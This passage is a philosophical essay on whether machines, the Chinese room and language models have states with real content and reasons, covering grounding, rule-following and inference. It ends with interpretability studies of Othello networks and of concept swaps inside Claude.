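In her 1984 book, the American philosopher Ruth Millikan explained what a state is about by what it is for. A heart makes a noise and pumps blood, but it is for pumping, because pumping helped earlier animals with hearts survive and have offspring. A frog shoots out its tongue at any small dark thing that moves, including a pellet thrown by an experimenter. On Millikan's account, the state that triggers the tongue is about food, because it helped the frog's ancestors only when the moving thing was food. The pellet therefore fools the frog, even though it causes the state as reliably as a fly does.

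Our ancestors didn't evolve to detect hamburgers, so a theory of this kind also needs functions that come from learning. In his later work, Dretske argued that if an animal keeps a response because a state inside it has been a good sign of food, that state acquires the function of indicating food. He agreed with Searle that adding machines don't literally add, because we are the ones adding when we use them. But by his standard, a robot that had learnt from experience which of its camera states to respond to by reaching could have states with content of their own.

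The drawback is that content depends on the past. If lightning in a swamp produced an exact copy of you by chance, the copy would walk to a restaurant and order a hamburger, but according to Dretske it would have no beliefs about hamburgers, just as a perfect forgery is not a banknote. Many people find this absurd. It does seem wrong to say that your copy has nothing in mind when it orders, and a defender can make this less implausible only by adding that the copy would begin to acquire content as soon as it started to learn from experience.

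### Other symbols

A state might instead get its content from its connections with other states. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a computer's state represents kiwis because it is connected to states for "bird" and "flightless", which are connected to further states. Philosophers call these connections the state's inferential or conceptual role. This theory is the most favourable to the sealed room, where a good enough program would connect *hanbaobao* with beef, buns, restaurants and eating, and use those connections to work out its answers.

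Harnad illustrated his objection, which he published in 1990 as the symbol grounding problem, with someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. She looks up *hanbaobao* (hamburger) and finds a row of characters, then looks up each of those and finds more characters. However long she continues, nothing in the dictionary connects the characters to actual hamburgers. If she already speaks English, she might decipher them, as scholars have deciphered ancient scripts, but only because she knows what people tend to write about. A learner with no first language would have no way to begin.

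Harnad proposed connecting some of the symbols to an ability to recognise things through the senses, and using those symbols to define the others. Someone who can recognise horses and stripes can learn from a book that a zebra is a horse with stripes, and will then recognise a zebra when she sees one. Perhaps only a few words need to be connected to the senses directly. In 2016 Philippe Vincent-Lamarre, Harnad and colleagues found that about 1 per cent of a dictionary's words were enough to define all the others.

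On this view, 99 per cent of the words still depend on connections. These connections also rule out most wrong readings. They do not rule out swapping rice and wheat, but a few links to the world at the right places could.

### Borrowed meaning

None of these theories would satisfy Searle, who holds that only mental states have intentionality of their own. In 1980 he wrote that the intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds of those who program them and ...". On his view, whether *hanbaobao* is used in the room, by the robot or by the language model, it is about hamburgers only in the way that a road sign is about a town.

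His critics answer that what a thing is about can differ from what people take it to be about. A photograph of Turing is of Turing even if everybody who looks at it takes him for someone else. This is a fair objection to the idea that, outside minds, only interpretation can make a thing be about something. But nothing inside a photograph uses it to find Turing, so the photograph falls well short of a thought about him.

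Dennett argued against the distinction between original and derived intentionality by claiming that human intentionality is derived too. One of his examples from 1987 is a vending machine that accepts American quarters. A coin of the right size and weight puts it into a certain state, which we take to mean "quarter". Its owners then move it to Panama to accept quarter-balboas, which put it into the same state. That state now means "quarter-balboa", and the machine makes a mistake when it accepts an American quarter. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so Searle would say that the state's meaning was always derived from the owners.

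Dennett then asks you to imagine that you want to see the twenty-fifth century. You have yourself frozen inside a robot that must find energy and avoid danger for hundreds of years, in conditions you can't foresee. It will need to form its own plans, but all its purposes derive from yours. Biologists similarly describe our bodies as machines that natural selection shaped to preserve genes. So if the robot's states have only borrowed meaning because of their origin, our own states have only borrowed meaning too.

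Searle can reply that natural selection has no purposes and so can't pass any on. That seems correct, but it still doesn't follow that a machine's states are about nothing for the machine itself just because people built it for their own ends. A robot that finds its own power stations depends on its states in a way that a road sign doesn't depend on its arrow. Dennett also claims that we attribute beliefs even to one another only because it helps us predict behaviour, but this doesn't follow from the example. One could equally conclude that natural selection gave us real beliefs, and that engineering might give machines real beliefs too.

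| Source of content | Sealed room | Robot | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable causes (early Dretske, Fodor) | Only through the people who write the notes | Yes, if real hamburgers are the basic cause | Perhaps, through the people who wrote the text |
| Function (Millikan, later Dretske) | Only what the designers gave it | Yes, if it learnt from success with hamburgers | Perhaps, if training favoured being right about them |
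| Inferential role | Yes, with a good enough program | Yes | Yes |
| Senses plus definitions (Harnad) | No | Yes | Not from text alone |
| A mind's own states (Searle) | No | No, unless its hardware has the brain's powers | No |
| Useful prediction (Dennett) | Yes, if it works fast enough | Yes | Yes |

### The octopus on the cable

Language models have made the last column a practical matter. In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagined two English speakers alone on separate islands who message each other through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything the two talk about, but it is excellent at spotting patterns and learns to predict how one speaker replies to the other. One day the octopus cuts the cable and takes over that speaker's side of the conversation.

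The octopus handles small talk well. When the remaining islander describes a catapult she has built for coconuts, he replies with the kind of praise she is used to. Then a bear attacks her, and she asks how to make a weapon from a few sticks. The octopus can't help because he doesn't know what "bear" or "stick" refers to. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and what speakers use them to communicate, which is usually something outside language. They conclude that a system can't learn meaning from the form of language alone.

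The story has turned out to be a poor prediction of what language models would be unable to say. Chatbots give sensible advice about bears, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports that ChatGPT readily explained how a hamburger differs from the word "hamburger". The octopus had overheard only two people, whereas a model learns from a large part of what people have written, including much about bears. Bender and Koller can reply that good advice doesn't prove that the adviser's words mean anything to it. But then the bear example no longer supports their conclusion, which has to rest on their definition of meaning, and whether a model's words mean anything to it again depends on the theories of content.

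One response is that human-written text is already connected to the world. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms because he got it from a community in which some people could tell them apart. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen use this reasoning to argue that a language model's words may also refer, since the strings it learns from have histories that connect them to things in the world.

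*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) starts from a similar idea but reaches a less favorable conclusion about language models. It argues that people connected their words with things through perception and action, and that their texts preserve those connections. A model that learns from the texts avoids the grounding problem without solving it. The model adds nothing to the grounding that people achieved, and can lose some of it when it makes things up.

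There is nothing wrong with borrowing a word, as Putnam did with "elm". But he had seen plenty of trees, and a speaker who had borrowed every word would be like Harnad's learner with no first language. The argument from history also applies to the slips of paper that Searle hands out, which came from Chinese speakers and refer to hamburgers, though he doesn't know it. If a model's words refer only because of their history, what it says can be true or false without the model understanding anything.

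Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière try to show that language models can have more than that. They call their version of the symbol grounding problem the vector grounding problem, because language models work on vectors, or lists of numers, where older programs worked on separate symbols. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports that they distinguish five things people mean by grounding: connections with the things referred to, with the senses and movement, with other words, with the people in a conversation, and with knowledge. They think the problem is about the first of these, and that a camera is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to have that connection.

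Their proposal resembles Millikan's. After a model has learnt to predict text, companies usually ask people to rate its answers, and further training strengthens whatever led to good ratings. Suppose raters mark down the claim that hamburgers contain ham. An internal state that helps the model avoid this claim survives training partly because of what hamburgers are made of, so it may have acquired the function of tracking that fact.

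This is the most promising of the replies because it identifies something a model has and Searle's slips lack. Its weakness is that raters reward answers they believe, and sometimes answers they merely like. A state that survives training because it pleases raters may have the function of tracking their opinions about hamburgers rather than hamburgers themselves. This doubt applies less to training that rewards a result nobody has to judge, such as whether a computer program runs, but such training connects the model's states to programs, not to hamburgers.

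*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* adds that if a model can refer at all, its reference will depend on the relations among its representations. For example, a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, which a causal link alone to one of the cities would hardly explain. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) asks whether a match between a model's internal structure and the structure of the world could be enough for its representations to be about the world. The case of rice and wheat suggests that it could not, unless something else determines what the structure represents.

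### Pictures, actions and promises

Many current models learn from more than text. Google DeepMind's RT-2 (2023) takes in camera images and written instructions and produces strings of numbers that control how a robot's arm moves, turns and grips. It closely resembles the robot Searle imagined himself inside, even in its numerical output. In *Agentic Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) define an agent as a system that acts, observes the effects and uses the feedback to adapt. Even a text model can be part of an agent if a surrounding program, which they call a harness, passes its commands to other software and returns the results.

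Searle would answer that a camera or a harness delivers only more symbols. That is true of what reaches the processor, but the brain also receives only electrical pulses from the eye. Causal and functional theories concern what produces the signals and what the system's success depends on, not how the signals look from inside. On those theories, a robot arm that learns to pick up hamburgers from repeatedly dropping them has a much stronger claim to having symbols about hamburgers than a model that has only seen labelled photographs. A model that orders a hamburger through a website and reads that it has arrived is somewhere in between.

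In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) follows the philosopher Robert Brandom in holding that to mean something is to take part in giving and asking for reasons. Someone who says that the hamburger is burnt commits herself to that claim. Others can challenge her, and she loses credibility if she is wrong. Fenoglio thinks that cameras or a body would not give a machine what it lacks. A language model's words enter this practice only when people take them up and assess them, so the people supply the meaning. He says that no test of ability could show otherwise, because meaning depends on having a position among people, but he leaves open whether future institutions might give a machine such a position.

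This explains well why a customer misled by a chatbot will complain to the company, but it is too strict as a theory of all content. The frog's state seems to be about food although nobody holds the frog to account, and a toddler who points at a hamburger and says "hamburger" means something by the word before she can defend a claim. Fenoglio supports his stricter standard by arguing that no fact about a system on its own determines which rule it is following. That idea comes from Wittgenstein, and its best-known defence uses the example of addition.

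### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the American philosopher Saul Kripke asks you to suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Somebody now asks you for 68 plus 57, and you say 125. A sceptic tells you that this is a mistake, because you have always used "plus" to mean *quus*. Quus gives the sum of two numbers if both are below 57, and otherwise gives 5. So, according to the sceptic, to use the word as you always have, you should answer 5.

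The sceptic's suggestion is mad, but it fits every sum you have ever done, so you can't refute him by pointing to your past answers. Saying that you learnt a general method, such as counting two heaps together, doesn't help either, because he will ask how you know that by "count" you didn't mean a procedure that works differently for heaps of 57 or more.

The same question arises for a machine. The hall with 288 people has 32 columns, so it can't receive a number with 33 binary digits, and its behaviour is consistent with any rule for such numbers. Machines also break down, so an adding machine that prints 5 for 68 plus 57 may be a broken adder or a working quadder. Kripke answers that which it is depends on what the designer intended, but the sceptic can then ask what made the designer's thought a thought about plus.

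The puzzle therefore applies to brains as much as to gates. The designer has a finite brain, has done a limited number of sums and sometimes forgets to carry. If facts about what a system has done and would do can't make it true that transistors add, they can't make it true that neurons add either. It is hard to see how any image or feeling you had when you last used the word "plus" could have contained an instruction about 68 and 57. This is a difficulty for Searle if he insists that we simply know, from our own case, which function we mean.

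A natural reply is to look at how the system gets its answers. Suppose one group of nine people handles the columns one after another, while a few helpers hold the carried digit. So far they have added only numbers below 57. In binary, 68 is 1000100 and 57 is 0111001. No column contains two 1s, so there is nothing to carry, and the group has handled each of these columns before in smaller sums. Following their cards, they produce 1111101, which is 125. To produce 5, or 0000101, they would have to write 0 in four columns where the cards require a 1. This hall lacks the extra people it would need to compute quus, who would check whether either number had reached 57 and, if so, replace the result with 5.

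So there is a fact about the hall that separates plus from quus, even though none of its past answers does, and there may be a similar fact about the mechanisms in a brain. From the fact about the hall, we can work out what the group would do with a longer number if they had the time, but not yet what they ought to do. If person 7 dozes off and writes a 1 for a 0, her dozing is as much a part of what happened as her card is, and the sceptic can ask why we count the 1 as a mistake.

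Millikan's theory offers an answer, which she worked out for hoverflies in 1990. When a male hoverfly sees a female, he turns on to a course that will intercept her. Infinitely many rules fit all the turns hoverflies have ever made, including rules with exceptions for angles that have never come up. But those exceptions don't help explain why the turns led males to females, and so why there are hoverflies today. A male who turns the wrong way has therefore made a mistake, although nobody designed him and he has never thought of a rule. Similarly, people keep teaching children to add in columns because the totals match what they get when they count their sheep or their money. An exception for numbers nobody had added wouldn't help explain why the teaching continues.

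The sceptic can object that this argument assumes we should prefer the simpler explanation. It does, but so does our conclusion that bread will nourish us tomorrow because it always has. If that preference is unreasonable, we should doubt our everyday predictions as well as the meaning of "plus".

Kripke concluded instead, on Wittgenstein's behalf, that no fact about a person alone makes her mean plus, and that we say she does when her answers agree with ours often enough for us to rely on her. Fenoglio's view of language models draws heavily on this. But a community is also finite and has used only some of the numbers, so the sceptic could ask whether all of us together have meant quus.

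If Millikan is right, the standard that makes a machine's answer a mistake can come from different sources. For the nine adders, it comes from the organiser who wrote the cards. A machine that had learnt to add from its own failures, by running short of what it needed whenever its totals were wrong, would get its standard from its own history, just as a hoverfly gets its standard from the history of its species.

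## Answering for a reason and answering by a mechanism

When somebody enters 68 plus 57 into a calculator, it shows 125. In one sense it shows 125 because that is the right answer, since its makers tested the design and would have changed it if the sums had come out wrong. But that was the makers' reason for building the machine as they did. It is less clear that the machine itself has a reason for showing 125.

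Philosophers distinguish conforming to a reason from acting on it. A car that stalls at a crossing just as the lights turn red stops where it should, but not because of the lights. The driver in the next lane brakes because she sees the red light, so she acts on a reason that the stalled car only conforms to. A car that brakes by itself when its camera detects a red light is harder to classify. It wouldn't have stopped if the lights had been green, yet few people would say that the red light was the car's own reason for stopping. Similarly, the calculator's answer depends on the numbers, as it should, and the question is what else it would take for the numbers to be its reason.

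### Saying "red"

The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought that answering for a reason requires a grasp of what follows from what. Brandom, in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, explains this with a parrot that says "That's red" whenever it sees something red. A human observer might make the same noise on the same occasions. A thermostat responds to temperature just as reliably, and even a lump of iron sorts its surroundings into two kinds by rusting in some and not in others. In *Centrality of Sellars Two Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom calls what the parrot and the observer share a "reliable differential responsive disposition".

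The parrot doesn't treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green" or as implying "That's coloured", and it doesn't know that "That's red" follows from "That's scarlet". Brandom reports that, for Sellars, grasping a concept means being able to tell in practice which inferences of this sort are good. On this view, nobody could have just one concept, because there would be no others to connect it to by inference.

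A trainer could teach the parrot to say "coloured" after "red" and to shriek when anyone calls something both red and green. Two people with NAND cards could raise the same alarm by passing on a 1 whenever the slips for "red" and "green" are both 1s. If Brandom dismisses each addition as one more trained response, it is hard to say what a child gains when her parents correct her in much the same way. If he accepts that enough of them add up to a grasp of "red", then a mechanism can have that grasp. He could reply that the child also corrects herself, taking back "red" when she discovers that the thing is green. That is a good reply, but self-correction is another ability that a designer could try to build.

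### Rules that preserve truth

*Semantic engines* (Haugeland, 1981) explains why reasoning seems to need a homunculus. Whether a rule of reasoning applies to a thought depends on what the thought means, so something in the head must apparently understand the thoughts to apply the rules. Computers offer a way out, because symbols can lead "two lives", as marks that a machine moves around according to their shapes and as statements about the world. If the rules for moving the marks preserve truth, a machine that starts with true statements will produce only true ones, even though it responds only to shapes. In Haugeland's words, "if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself". He calls such a machine a semantic engine, a name he credits to Dennett.

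Fodor based a theory of the mind on this idea. He held that thoughts are sentence-like states of the brain, which cause one another in ways that respect their meanings. For example, your beliefs that it rained and that rain wets the streets physically cause you to believe that the streets are wet, which also follows logically from them. Bogdan's *Does Semantics Run the Psyche* (2015) questions whether cognition in general works like this, but some cases are enough to show that a mechanism can follow logic.

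Two people with NAND cards can make a very small semantic engine. One input slip stands for "If the harvest fails, the price of rice rises", and the other for "The harvest fails". The output slip stands for "The price of rice rises". A 1 on a slip means the hall accepts that sentence. Together, the two people compute AND, so the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1.

Let P be "The harvest fails" and Q "The price of rice rises". Logicians usually count "if P then Q" as false only when P is true and Q is false. If the organiser hands in a 1 for each premise that is true and a 0 for each that is false, there are four cases:

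| P | Q | If P then Q | Slips for "if P then Q" and P | Slip passed on for Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | 1, 1 | 1 |
| True | False | False | 0, 1 | 0 |
| False | True | True | 1, 0 | 0 |
| False | False | True | 1, 0 | 0 |

The device passes on a 1 only in the first case, where Q is true, so it never goes from true premises to a false conclusion. In the third case Q is true but the device gives a 0. Its 0 means that these premises don't establish Q, not that Q is false.

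This device handles only one conditional, but seventy people can handle any conditional by its form. Suppose each sentence has an eight-bit code, and a conditional is written as the code for its "if" part followed by the code for its "then" part. Forty people compare the "if" code, bit by bit, with the code of the other premise. Fourteen more combine the eight results into a single match slip, which is a 1 if the codes are identical. The last sixteen pass on the "then" code if the match slip is a 1, and eight 0s if it isn't. Eight 0s mean "no conclusion", which leaves codes for 255 sentences and therefore 65,025 conditionals. A hall that looked up its conclusions would need a separate card for each conditional.

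The organiser could decide that the codes are about rain and wet streets instead of harvests and rice. The seventy people would pass the same slips, and their conclusions would still be true whenever the premises were. Their reliability depends, however, on how she reads the conditional. If she took it to mean "either P or Q", the group would go from "Either the harvest fails or the price rises" and "The harvest fails" to "The price rises", which might be false even if both premises were true. Reading it as "P and Q" would not cause this problem. Haugeland makes a similar point with strings of fifteen arithmetical symbols that look like gibberish. We could reassign the symbols' usual meanings among them in over a trillion ways, and we prefer one that turns the strings into true equations such as 12 × 4 = 48. Requiring the results to be true therefore rules out many readings but, as with rice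 and wheat, leaves others open.

The seventy people's conclusion does depend on its logical grounds, which is valuable. If the organiser changes one bit of the premise about the harvest, they no longer reach the conclusion about rice. But suppose she seats people wrongly, so that they compare the other premise with the "then" code and pass on the "if" code. They now infer "The harvest fails" from "If the harvest fails, the price rises" and "The price rises". This is a fallacy, since the price might rise because of a new tax. The group works as smoothly as before, and nothing in it detects that the premises don't support the conclusion.

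Most everyday reasons don't guarantee their conclusions. A failed harvest usually raises the price of rice, but a government might fix the price. Haugeland says people are "both less and much more than automatic truth-preservers". A machine can work with weaker reasons too, since it can follow a rule of thumb exactly. A chess program might have a rule never to trade its queen for a pawn. It would follow the rule without error and sometimes lose because of it, since such a sacrifice is occasionally brilliant. With rules like these, getting the syntax right no longer guarantees that the semantics will come out right.

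### What the tortoise refused

Telling the badly seated group what supports what, by giving it a slip that states the correct rule, can't be enough to fix the problem. Lewis Carroll showed why in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895). In an introduction with the same title, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) report that nobody replied to the piece in Carroll's lifetime, although it is now a classic.

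In Carroll's dialogue, the tortoise accepts two statements:

- A: If two things both equal a third, they equal each other.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle both equal some third thing.

Achilles wants the tortoise to accept Z, that the two sides are equal to each other. The tortoise says it doesn't yet accept C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. Achilles asks it to accept C, and it does, but it still doesn't accept Z. It points out that someone might accept A, B and C without accepting D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles writes D in his notebook, and then E. Months later the tortoise has counted a thousand and one steps and expects several million more.

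The seventy people would be in Achilles's position if the organiser replaced their instruction cards with his notebook. They could hold any number of true slips about what follows from what, but they would reach no conclusion, because nobody would have instructions for using them. If she gave back the cards, they could go from the two premises to the conclusion without a slip for C. Grasping grounds therefore can't consist only in holding more sentences, because at some point the system has to move from one sentence to another.

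This counts against an inner judge as much as against the notebook. Suppose the hall employed a logician who approved each conclusion before it went out. She would think "These premises support Z" and would still have to get from that thought to approving Z. If she needed another thought to do so, she would never finish. If she didn't, she would be taking a step that no judge had approved, which raises the question of why the seventy people couldn't take such a step without her. So reasoning needs a basic level of transitions that simply follow a rule, in brains as well as in machines. But Carroll's argument doesn't imply that every such transition is reasoning, since iron also rusts without needing a further premise, and rusting isn't reasoning.

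Philosophers often assume that someone who says "It is raining, therefore the streets will be wet" has left out the premise "If it is raining, the streets will be wet". Brandom uses Carroll's problem against this view, which Sellars called a "received dogma". Sellars thought the meanings of "raining" and "wet" already made the inference good, and that accepting it was part of grasping those concepts. The organiser could build the hall either way, by supplying the conditional on a slip or by having someone turn the slip for rain directly into the slip for wet streets. In the second hall the conditional isn't written on any slip, but the hall still depends on it. If somebody put a roof over the street, the written conditional would be easier to withdraw than the built-in step.

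### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes waking up, remembering that it rained in the night and concluding that the streets are wet. His belief about the rain helped to cause his belief about the streets, but he thinks inference requires more than that. He gives the example of a depressive who can't think about how much fun he is having without then thinking about how much suffering there is in the world. The first thought causes the second because of what it is about, but the depressive isn't inferring one from the other. Boghossian therefore requires that a reasoner take the premises to support the conclusion, and draw it for that reason.

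If taking is a mental state with its own content, Carroll's regress could arise in two ways. If the reasoner reaches that state by inference, she needs an earlier taking for that inference. Using the state to go from "P supports Q" and "P" to "Q" also looks like an inference, which would need its own taking.

Boghossian (2018), in *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference*, answers that the most basic takings come from intuition, a vivid impression that the conclusion must be true if the premises are. To show that a taking can then guide reasoning without further inference, he describes a tennis player who intends to play a backhand if the ball comes to his left and a forehand if it comes to his right. This intention guides his strokes without his reasoning from it. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, replies that the player does infer, though unconsciously, because he combines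 his intention with his belief that the ball is coming to his left.

Either answer strengthens the case that the hall can understand. If Boghossian is right, a state of the form "if this, then that" can guide what happens next without further inference, as a NAND card does. If Smithies is right, the player draws a conclusion without first taking the premises to support it.

In *Against the Taking Condition*, McHugh and Way (2016) also worry that the condition demands too much sophistication. To believe that one thing supports another, you need the concept of support, which young children may not have. Smithies gives the example of a toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" She seems to know that her father is home, and it is hard to see how she could know this except by inference. Wright (2012) likewise concluded that we should drop the condition.

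Smithies's more damaging objection is that a taking could itself cause a belief by mere association. Suppose the depressive takes his having fun to support the claim that the world is full of suffering, and this somehow makes him believe that he is the King of Spain. He clearly hasn't inferred that. If the same thoughts caused him, in the same way, to believe that the world is full of suffering, he would meet Boghossian's condition and still not have inferred anything. Whether he has made an inference depends on whether the premises cause the conclusion in the right way, and Boghossian admits that his condition doesn't define that way.

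### Being ready to take it back

Broome (2012), in *Comments on Boghossian*, tries to explain the right way in terms of what the reasoner is disposed to do. He thinks reasoning is following a rule, and that following a rule means acting on a disposition both to do something and for it to seem right. If someone asks you what nine times six is, you may say "54" without thinking, and it seems right. You would give up this answer if you checked it, for instance by taking 6 from 60, and it no longer seemed right. If someone asks you to pick a number at random and you pick 125, there is nothing to check. The depressive's thought about suffering seems to be like the random number, since he isn't trying to get from one thought to the other correctly.

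Broome doesn't think seeming right is a feeling, although a feeling may go with it. He accepts that processes you don't control determine what seems right to you, but compares this to signing a letter, where you don't choose each movement of your fingers and are still the one who signs. He also counts people who follow a bad rule as reasoning, so the badly seated group's fallacy doesn't by itself show that the group isn't reasoning. Many people commit the same fallacy, but they can usually come to see that it is a mistake, and the group has no means of doing so.

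Hlobil, in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference* (2014), thinks a theory of inference should explain why it is so odd to draw a conclusion while judging that the premises don't support it. McHugh and Way give the example of someone who concludes from her horoscope that she will pass a test, while judging that the horoscope is no evidence that she will. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, in *Inferential Transitions*, start from steps between thoughts that follow rules built into the mind. They think such a step already involves an implicit appreciation of the rule, and that explicit appreciation also requires a disposition to endorse the step.

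### What the hall could do

The seventy people already take steps by built-in rules, so they meet Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's basic requirement if their slips count as thoughts. They also have something that looks a little like a taking. In the properly seated group, the match slip is a 1 when the premises support the conclusion, and the conclusion comes out because the slip is a 1. But McHugh and Way distinguish treating premises as supporting a conclusion from representing them as supporting it. A person can treat a bridge as safe by walking across it, without thinking about its safety. The group treats its premises as support in this way, but it uses the match slip only to let the conclusion through, so there is little reason to say that the slip represents support. There would be more reason to say so if other people in the hall used the slip to answer "Does that follow?", to object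 to somebody else's argument, or to block a conclusion that the hall had judged unsupported. Blocking such conclusions would also prevent the oddity that interests Hlobil.

Adding people to the hall could give it the readiness to check that Broome describes. One group might look up nine sixes in a table while another subtracts 6 from 60. If the results differed, a third group would withdraw the answer and start again with repeated addition. The hall could also test the fallacious rule on past years. It would find a year in which the price of rice had risen after a good harvest, and could then replace the rule in its stored program.

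The people who do the checking follow their cards as blindly as everyone else, but if Carroll is right, our own checking also ends in steps we don't check. The classmate with the counters can check a sum by counting again, and check his counting by asking a friend to count, but eventually he just accepts a result.

The hall could also defend its conclusions. If asked why the price of rice will rise, it could print the premise about the harvest. This would report its reason only if that premise had led to the conclusion, which an observer could test by changing the premise and running the hall again. People don't always pass such tests, since, as Smithies points out, we sometimes act for one reason while believing that we acted for another. When a language model explains how it did a sum, we can likewise ask whether the explanation describes what it actually did.

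Boghossian would still exclude the hall. He rules out "machine inferences" because we don't hold machines responsible for their reasoning, though we may blame their designers or users. He compares such inferences to digestion, which can go well or badly without our being responsible for it. Smithies objects that this argument would also rule out toddlers and dogs. We don't blame them for what they do, yet they can act for good or bad reasons. Being answerable to other people may require an ability to reflect on one's reasons. A toddler lacks that ability but can still have reasons.

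Boghossian could instead require the vivid impression that the conclusion must be true. If the impression has to be conscious, the hall may well lack it, but people often lack it too. Boghossian admits that in quick, ordinary inferences, like the one about the wet streets, we aren't aware of taking the premises to support the conclusion, but he says we do so tacitly. Smithies objects that a tacit state can't justify a belief the way Boghossian needs an intuition to, because intuitions justify beliefs by how things consciously seem. And if tacit states are enough in people, Boghossian needs another reason to deny that slips in the hall could play the same role. He could still object that the slips aren't about anything.

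## What the insides of language models show

Researchers can stop a language model halfway through an answer, change a few of its numbers and let it carry on. Nobody can do this with the hall, because it has never been built. Anyone who has a model's files can read every number in it, whereas a brain scanner typically gives the average activity of hundreds of thousands of neurons at a time. Keller and Eisenmann (2026) point out in *Understanding Large Language Models* that the hardware consists of logic gates that follow simple rules, and the software is a well-defined series of multiplications and additions. The smallest parts of a language model therefore understand nothing, and people with NAND cards could do their work.

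A model processes text in stages called layers. After each layer, its internal state is a long list of numbers for each token. To read that state, researchers often train a probe, a small separate program that learns to predict some fact from the numbers. Keller and Eisenmann describe a probe that Lennart Bürger and colleagues trained in 2024 on true and false statements. Using the numbers at the twelfth layer of Llama-3-8B, it classified new statements as true or false with 94 per cent accuracy. But a probe can find information that the model never uses, just as a visitor to the hall could tell the time from shadows on the floor that have no effect on the slips. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers change the numbers and check whether the output changes as it should.

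### A game known only from its moves

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as a language model to predict the next move in Othello, a game in which two players put discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. The network received only lists of moves, with no description of the board. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, it predicted an illegal move about once in 10,000 attempts. Li and colleagues also trained another copy without any of the games that began with one particular opening move. That copy still predicted legal moves almost every time in such games, so it hadn't simply memorised them.

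Using a probe, the researchers could read from the network's internal state whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of about 1.7 per cent. They then altered the state so that one disc appeared to have changed colour. The network then predicted the moves legal on the altered board, with an average of 0.12 mistakes per position. Without the alteration, its predictions averaged 2.68 mistakes when scored against the altered board. In 2023 Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg found that the network classifies discs as "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move. A much simpler probe could read these labels with about 99 per cent accuracy.

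These results count against the idea that a network trained to predict the next item can learn only how often items follow one another. They also support the claim that such a network has a model of what depends on what, which Dellsén's account of understanding requires. They are much weaker evidence about what the network's states refer to, because a network trained on the moves of any other game with the same rules would have had the same states, whether the pieces were discs on a board or soldiers in a field.

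### Replacing a spider with an ant

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues looked for something similar in Claude, Anthropic's family of language models. They used a new tool called the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, they calculated which pattern of numbers makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later, on average across a thousand texts. When applied to an internal state, the lens lists the words the model is most ready to produce, including some it never produces.

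Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 8. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the researchers found it in the middle layers using the lens. When they replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" and left the rest of the state unchanged, the answer changed to 6. They tried this on 50 questions with an unstated middle step, choosing a replacement of the same kind at random. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each gave the right answer for the replacement in 70 per cent of trials, and the smaller Haiku 4.5 did so in 54 per cent.

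The model seems to use the animal to find the number. Swapping the middle step ("spider") took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answer ("8"), typically by about 17 per cent of the model's depth. If swapping the animal worked only because the pattern for "spider" contained some of the pattern for "8", both swaps should have worked in the same layers.

If a model keeps a record of something, it should be able to use the same record for many questions. Gurnee and colleagues tested this by replacing a model's record of France with its record of China. The model then gave China's capital, language and continent in response to prompts about France. Across 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, the right answer for the replacement ranked first in 76, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the change. Countries worked best and number words worked poorly,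 either because the model handles small numbers differently or because the lens is bad at finding them. So there is good evidence of a shared record for some subjects and little for others.

In another experiment, researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 a Spanish passage that never mentioned Spanish. They replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French" and gave the model several tasks.

| Task | Answer before | Answer after |
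|---|---|---|
| Name the language of the passage | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Give the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | More Spanish | More Spanish |
| Spot a French sentence inserted in the passage | Yes | Yes |

Across eight passages, the answers to questions like the first four followed the replacement almost every time, while the other two tasks hardly changed. The model has information about the language in one form that it can report and reason with, and in a separate form that keeps it writing Spanish, so it is hard to say whether the altered model knows what language it is reading. The same difficulty can arise with people. Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a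 Global Workspace in Language Models*, mention visual illusions that fool conscious perception but not necessarily hand movements.

The researchers also removed the ten strongest patterns at each token, across a range of layers. With the widest range, Sonnet 4.5 got almost none of the two-step questions right, but it still classified the sentiment of texts and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. The removal harmed its school mathematics much less when it could write out its working, because it could then store on the page what it could no longer hold internally, much as the operator in the Chinese room uses scratch paper.

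Anthropic was studying its own models, so an outside check is valuable. Nanda, who leads such research at Google DeepMind, reports in the commentary that he replicated the main results on Qwen 3.6 27B, a model whose parameters are public. The results convinced him that models have some working memory of this kind. He is less sure of its finer details, and he thinks the lens finds it only approximately. One reason is that the basic version of the lens can identify a concept only if the model has a single token for it.

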